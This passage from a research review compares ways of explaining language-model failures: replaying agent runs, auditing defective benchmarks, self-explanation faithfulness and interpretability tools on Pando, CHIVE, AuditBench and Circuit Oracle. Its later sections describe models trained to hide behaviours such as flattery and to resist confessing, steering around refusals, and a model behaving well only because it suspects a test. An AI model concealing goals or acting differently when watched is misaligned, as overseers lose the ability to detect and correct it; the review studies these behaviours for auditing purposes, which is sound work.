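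Canale and Soulis (2026) report a more favourable result in *ReplayRCA*. They asked 13 models to read a failed run and propose one replacement action at a step of their choice. They restored the state before that step, took the proposed action and let the original agent continue five times. They subtracted the success rate after replaying the agent's own action, so that a lucky second attempt didn't count as a repair. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, and the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

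Agreement with labels can be a poor measure of how well a language model explains failures from the text alone. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step scores 67% to 96% on existing benchmarks. When they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

The two studies are compatible because a repair can work without undoing the earliest cause, as Canale and Soulis accept. The same is true of steering. If an agent has read an outdated refund policy, having it open the current one just before it issues the refund might be enough, whatever led it to the old policy. The repair scores therefore support using a model's reading of a log to fix a run, but they are weaker evidence that its account of the cause is true.

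Restarting a run also requires care. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position in the random number stream. Comparing only the copies would have wrongly suggested that the replay was exact.

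### When the task is at fault

Sometimes a model is marked wrong only because the answer key is incorrect or a hidden test requires something the prompt never mentions. Contrastive attribution can't reveal this, because it assumes the reference answer is correct. With a faulty answer key, it would produce a normal-looking heatmap of why the model chose the right answer over the wrong one.

ErrorMap has a similar limitation. Its analyst is told that the answer was marked incorrect and may leave a diagnosis blank, but none of the 17 categories is for faulty questions.

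A model that reads the task along with the answer can catch failures caused by a defective task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model the rule that a task is defective if its tests require something the prompt doesn't tell the agent. If a prompt asks for a function without naming it, and the tests call `get_evens`, most competent programmers would fail. The task is then at fault even if the agent's program was also wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used a similar automated audit to find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them.

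In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang measured how well models separate task defects from an agent's own failures on programming tasks. Two people who classified the same failures agreed at 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833, but this access did not help every model. Weaker judges blamed the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent. Another version of the paper found that the share of defective tasks varied considerably between two benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a fixed percentage of failures is spurious.

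Judges can also wrongly attribute failures to the agent. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) sorted failures on translated agent tasks into faulty translations, faulty scoring and agent failures. Speakers of the languages confirmed 84 of the 91 cases that the automatic check had attributed to the agent. In Japanese, however, they agreed with only 68% of all verdicts and traced several supposed agent failures to the translation.

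As with agent logs, running something is more convincing than reading. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes audits of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, requires that a known correct solution pass the tests reliably within the allowed time and resources. If that solution doesn't pass reliably, explaining why a model failed is of little use.

### Asking the model that failed

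A model generates the explanation of its failure in a separate calculation from the one that produced the failure. Its explanation is therefore not necessarily more trustworthy than an outsider's, even though both calculations took place in the same network. When a user asks "Why did you say Sydney?", the model can answer that people often mistake Sydney for the capital. People do make that mistake, but the model's error may have come from the office mentioned in the prompt.

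How often such explanations match the real cause depends on the model, the kind of influence and the test, so a published rate applies only to the combination measured. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that faithfulness has no fixed answer key. The same explanation can be true of one model and false of another, and it can become false when training changes the model.

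The rate can also mislead if it covers only the cases where the suspected influence was real. Suppose we remove "Sydney office" from 100 variants of the prompt, and the answer changes in 40 of them. If the model had mentioned the office in 10 of those 40 explanations, it named the real cause 25% of the time. But if it had also mentioned the office in 15 of the other 60, also 25%, we can't use its explanations to tell when the office mattered.

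Researchers have begun to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks, including judging whether a short message is positive or negative. The researchers estimated which word had influenced each prediction most, wrote explanations that named this word, and trained the models on them. They also tested whether the improvement carried over to other styles of explanation.

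The 2026 study takes its training signal from changes to the input, so the target can change with the model's behaviour. It also found that models that had learned from example answers struggled to mention influential factors in their explanations, even when they had correctly identified those factors as influential, so a lack of information isn't the only problem.

Naming one influential word in a short message is much easier than explaining why an agent went wrong after 12,000 tokens. A model could also score better by learning which words usually influence models like itself, without learning to report on its own computation. One could test for this by training a second model on the first one's explanations. If the second model explained the first one's answers equally well on new prompts, the first model's access to its own network would have added nothing.

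## Does looking inside the model improve on explanations from the text alone?

Researchers can measure what a heatmap or an attribution graph adds by having the same explainer predict the model's output on edited prompts, once from the text alone and once with the heatmap or graph as well.

The comparison can still mislead if the text-only explainer is weaker than it needs to be. Suppose an explainer predicts better with a heatmap, but would have predicted just as well after asking the model why it gave its answer. Then the heatmap contained nothing that a question couldn't have brought out. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on what internal evidence can add. Let $D$ be the known inputs and outputs, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the internal evidence, and $Y$ the output on a new input $X$. If Acc is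 the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the output beyond the other evidence. If $W$ reveals nothing more, the gain is zero. But real explainers are not perfect predictors. They overlook things in the text, so internal evidence may help by drawing their attention to something they missed, or hurt by distracting them.

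### Models with a known hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2 2B 720 times, each time on a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision. In one scenario, the model is given ten fields describing a car, such as its brand, colour, mileage and price, and decides whether to buy it. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses only one to four of the fields. For example, one policy rule leads to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

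A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give confident but false reasons, which named only fields that the rule ignored. The rest learned no explanations.

An agent then received ten inputs with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the other 90 inputs in the test set. The text-only agent had nothing else to go on. Another agent also received the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". Each of the remaining agents received the output of one internal method instead. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with margins of about two points either way:

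| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models' own explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, RelP improved on the text-only agent by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively, and plain gradients improved on it by a little under 3. Circuit tracing did slightly worse than using no internal evidence in two of the three groups.

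RelP was better at finding the right fields than these accuracies suggest. Without explanations, 90% of the fields that the RelP agent named belonged to the rule, compared with 69% for the text-only agent. But an agent can know that price matters without knowing the price at which the decision changes, and a four-field tree has 15 decision points. On four-field trees, even the RelP agent predicted only 61% of decisions correctly.

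Part of RelP's gain may come from compensating for GPT-5.1's poor use of the examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a vote among them. The program used no evidence from inside the model, but it was correct 77.1% of the time without explanations and 78.5% of the time with false ones. With false explanations, it was almost level with RelP. The program had an advantage because the researchers designed it knowing that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about a natural failure. Still, the examples evidently contained more information than the text-only agent got out of them.

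RelP's advantage over the text-only agent shrank as the number of examples grew. With three examples instead of ten, RelP led by about 10 points on the models that gave no explanation or a false one.

### Why gradients helped and features did not

To find out why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car models and calculated the methods' scores for each of five fields. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was scored, what value it had, and whether the rule used it.

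Whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of the variation in plain gradient scores. It explained about 2% or less for sparse autoencoder features and for the logit lens, which reads intermediate vectors as if they were the final one. The logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself, so "colour" had a similar score whether or not colour affected the decision. Unlike the gradients, these two methods showed what the model represented rather than what it used. Similarly, a strongly active Sydney feature may or may not affect the model's output.

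This analysis didn't include circuit tracing, so it doesn't explain why circuit tracing did poorly. One possible reason is that it used existing transcoders for Gemma-2, which may fit the fine-tuned copies badly. The fine-tuning also changed only the attention layers, whereas transcoders imitate the MLP layers. Circuit tracing treats attention weights as constants, but that can't be the whole problem, since RelP does too. However, RelP scores each field directly, while the user of a circuit graph has to work through features whose labels may have little to do with the rule.

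An automated search for a better method brought only small gains. A coding agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, including some that used attention weights and hidden states. The best one combined RelP with the model's own explanation and automatically generated candidate rules. On the two scenarios not used to develop it, it reached 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for RelP alone.

Pando is in some ways an easy test for the tools, because its models make yes-or-no decisions that depend on a few named fields, which is far simpler than most real behaviour. It also doesn't test explanations of failures, since the models followed their rules correctly on all the test inputs.

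### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues used behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Their pipeline, CHIVE, sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour. In the coding mistake mentioned earlier, Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 responses that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11.

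Opus then investigated each behaviour by making roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, again with 30 responses per edit. A separate model counted how many responses still showed the behaviour. When the function's parameters were called `a` and `b` instead of `max` and `min`, only one response in 30 contained the mistake.

The test for the interpretability tools consists of claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims are about edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and the false ones are about edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because Opus had picked them for testing. After the researchers removed claims with vague causes, effects that didn't recur, or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

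A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a label for each feature.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
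- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activity at a chosen token.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUC:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
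| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could make more calls and read more tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the instructions and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

### How the tools helped and misled

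The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't help and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

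In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the predictor estimated a 0.56 probability that changing this default would matter. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to xqc's fame, lowered its estimate to 0.32 and got the answer wrong.

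The MiniLM prediction may have been right partly because the tools made the predictor more likely to predict "no effect" in general. When the natural-language autoencoder changed a prediction, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time, whether or not the edit had an effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits without an effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits with one.

The descriptions linked the cause to the behaviour for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUC by just 0.001, so the transcript already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

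All three tools read activations, so they describe what is present in the network at a given token. This result therefore bears only indirectly on attribution graphs, which describe how much one unit contributed to another. Karvonen and colleagues think that causal claims may need access to the model's weights or circuits. It may also be that the activations contain the link and the tools fail to extract it. Pando gives some support to the first view, since RelP measures contributions and helped where features didn't. But circuit tracing also measures contributions, and it didn't help there.

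The test also excluded steering and activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out the step that gave the best evidence in the Haiku study of invented facts.

### Can internal tools suggest better hypotheses?

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this claim on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model kept giving a wrong answer although its reasoning led to the right one. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer.

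Two Claude models trained before the cases were published received a description of each behaviour without its cause. Each model listed its five best guesses, ten times per case. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case, and in all attempts for most cases. So a language model could have suggested these causes from the text alone. Four cases are too few to show that this is generally true, and a list of five guesses doesn't reveal which one is correct. To improve on the text alone, internal evidence would have to help choose between the guesses, and CHIVE tests whether it does.

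### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 CHIVE claims about its own behaviour, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. On new claims, it came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, a far more capable model.

The training carried over to a different kind of test. Users described a personal conflict and gave their opinion of who was at fault, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "Yes" in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% where it hadn't. Opus did so in 67% and 12%. Training on the written explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often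 wrong.

The gain doesn't seem to come from the model's access to its own network. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the claims about Llama, also predicted Llama's behaviour just as well as Llama did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or changed its view to please the user. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers see as evidence that access to the network matters.

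But those two models also did far worse than the outside model, which had no such training. Lack of access can't explain that gap, since the outside model had no access either. The observer's lead also depended on the format, since it and the outside model did about equally well when both could reason before answering.

### Finding behaviour that a model hides

Tools that look inside the model have done better at uncovering behaviour that researchers trained into a model and taught it to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

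The researchers then added one tool at a time. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0% and used no evidence from inside the model. A helper model wrote many varied texts, the model under study continued them outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. This gives the agent many more outputs to read, so the tool's lead over the internal tools comes partly from the extra evidence.

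Internal tools helped mainly with the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

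Some individual gains were very large. On one of the easier models, the agent never discovered the opposition to AI regulation through chat, but it did so in 88% of runs with an activation oracle. In another case, the prompts were generic, but the labels of the most active features included "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy". These labels led the agent to the right hypothesis, which it confirmed with targeted questions.

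Karvonen and colleagues think such models are easier to interpret because the hidden topic shows up where nothing in the prompt would explain it. In a natural failure, the cause is often in the prompt. For example, a feature for Sydney is expected when the prompt mentions the Sydney office.

A useful tool may also fail because the agent uses it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the output of some tools often pointed to the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it. Agents called a tool five or ten times and went back to chatting, followed false leads, or didn't recognise the answer when they saw it. *Pando* and CHIVE also measure a tool together with the reader of its output, so a better reader might get more from the same evidence.

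In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when many agents pooled their findings. These rates are for all the tools together, with no comparison to show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

### Why Circuit Oracle did better

Circuit Oracle, the group of agents that reads attribution graphs, matched or beat other methods on all three of its tasks. This looks like a contradiction of CHIVE and *Pando*, but the tests differ in what the text could reveal and in what the researchers compared:

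| Test | What the agent had to find | Could the text reveal it? | Compared with | Result for internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIVE | The effect of a prompt edit | Often, since the cause was in the prompt | The same agent with only the transcript | No gain |
| Pando | A hidden decision rule | Partly, through ten examples | The same agent with only the examples | A gain from RelP, none from circuit tracing |
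| AuditBench | A hidden behaviour | Only with the right prompts | The same agent with only chat | A gain on easier models |
| Circuit Oracle | A probe's reliance on irrelevant features, a secret word, a way around refusals | Hardly, in the first two tasks | Methods designed for each task | As good or better |

The tasks in Circuit Oracle are well suited to using internal evidence. The reasons for a probe's output never appear in the model's text, a model trained to keep a word secret won't write it, and getting around refusals by changing the model's internal activity requires access to that activity.

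Tan, Kabir and colleagues compared Circuit Oracle with other methods, but some of its success could come from having capable agents with steering tools. *Pando* gave its agent a fixed summary of each circuit graph, whereas Circuit Oracle's agents can follow a connection and test what they find. *Pando*'s poor result for circuit tracing may therefore not apply to Circuit Oracle. Running Circuit Oracle on CHIVE's claims, with and without the graph, would test more directly whether attribution graphs help to explain natural failures.

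### When is the text not enough?

Internal evidence has to improve on a cheap alternative. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Opus, plus the cost of running the model under study. For a failure on a short prompt, such as the Sydney one, a developer can edit the suspected words and see how the output changes.

Edits are much less informative for rare failures. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a batch of 30 responses contains no failure about 74% of the time, so a batch without failures after an edit is almost no evidence that the edit had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues left out behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses for this reason. Attribution could still trace a single recorded failure, because it needs only the text of that run.

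Edits are harder to test in long prompts and agent runs. A 12,000-token input may have hundreds of passages to try, and an agent's purchase or deleted file may be impossible to undo. Attribution could help choose which edit to try first. *Pando* provides some evidence for this, because RelP improved the agent's choice of fields much more than its predictions of the decisions. A fair test would give two agents the same failures and five edits each, show only one of them a heatmap, and count how often each finds an edit that removes the failure.

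Sometimes no clean edit exists. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE paper, one author gives the example of a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Ideally, one would make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm. Another example is an answer that the model represents as flawed, but whose flaw is too subtle for people to notice. The author considers such cases the most promising uses of internal tools, but CHIVE doesn't test them.

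A tool's errors are also hardest to detect in these cases. An internal reading might suggest that a model viewed breaking a rule as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have broken the rule otherwise, which is again a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims from such tools only as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, don't show what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Writing down that conclusion before using the tool would take little effort and would make clear which parts of the explanation came from inside the model.
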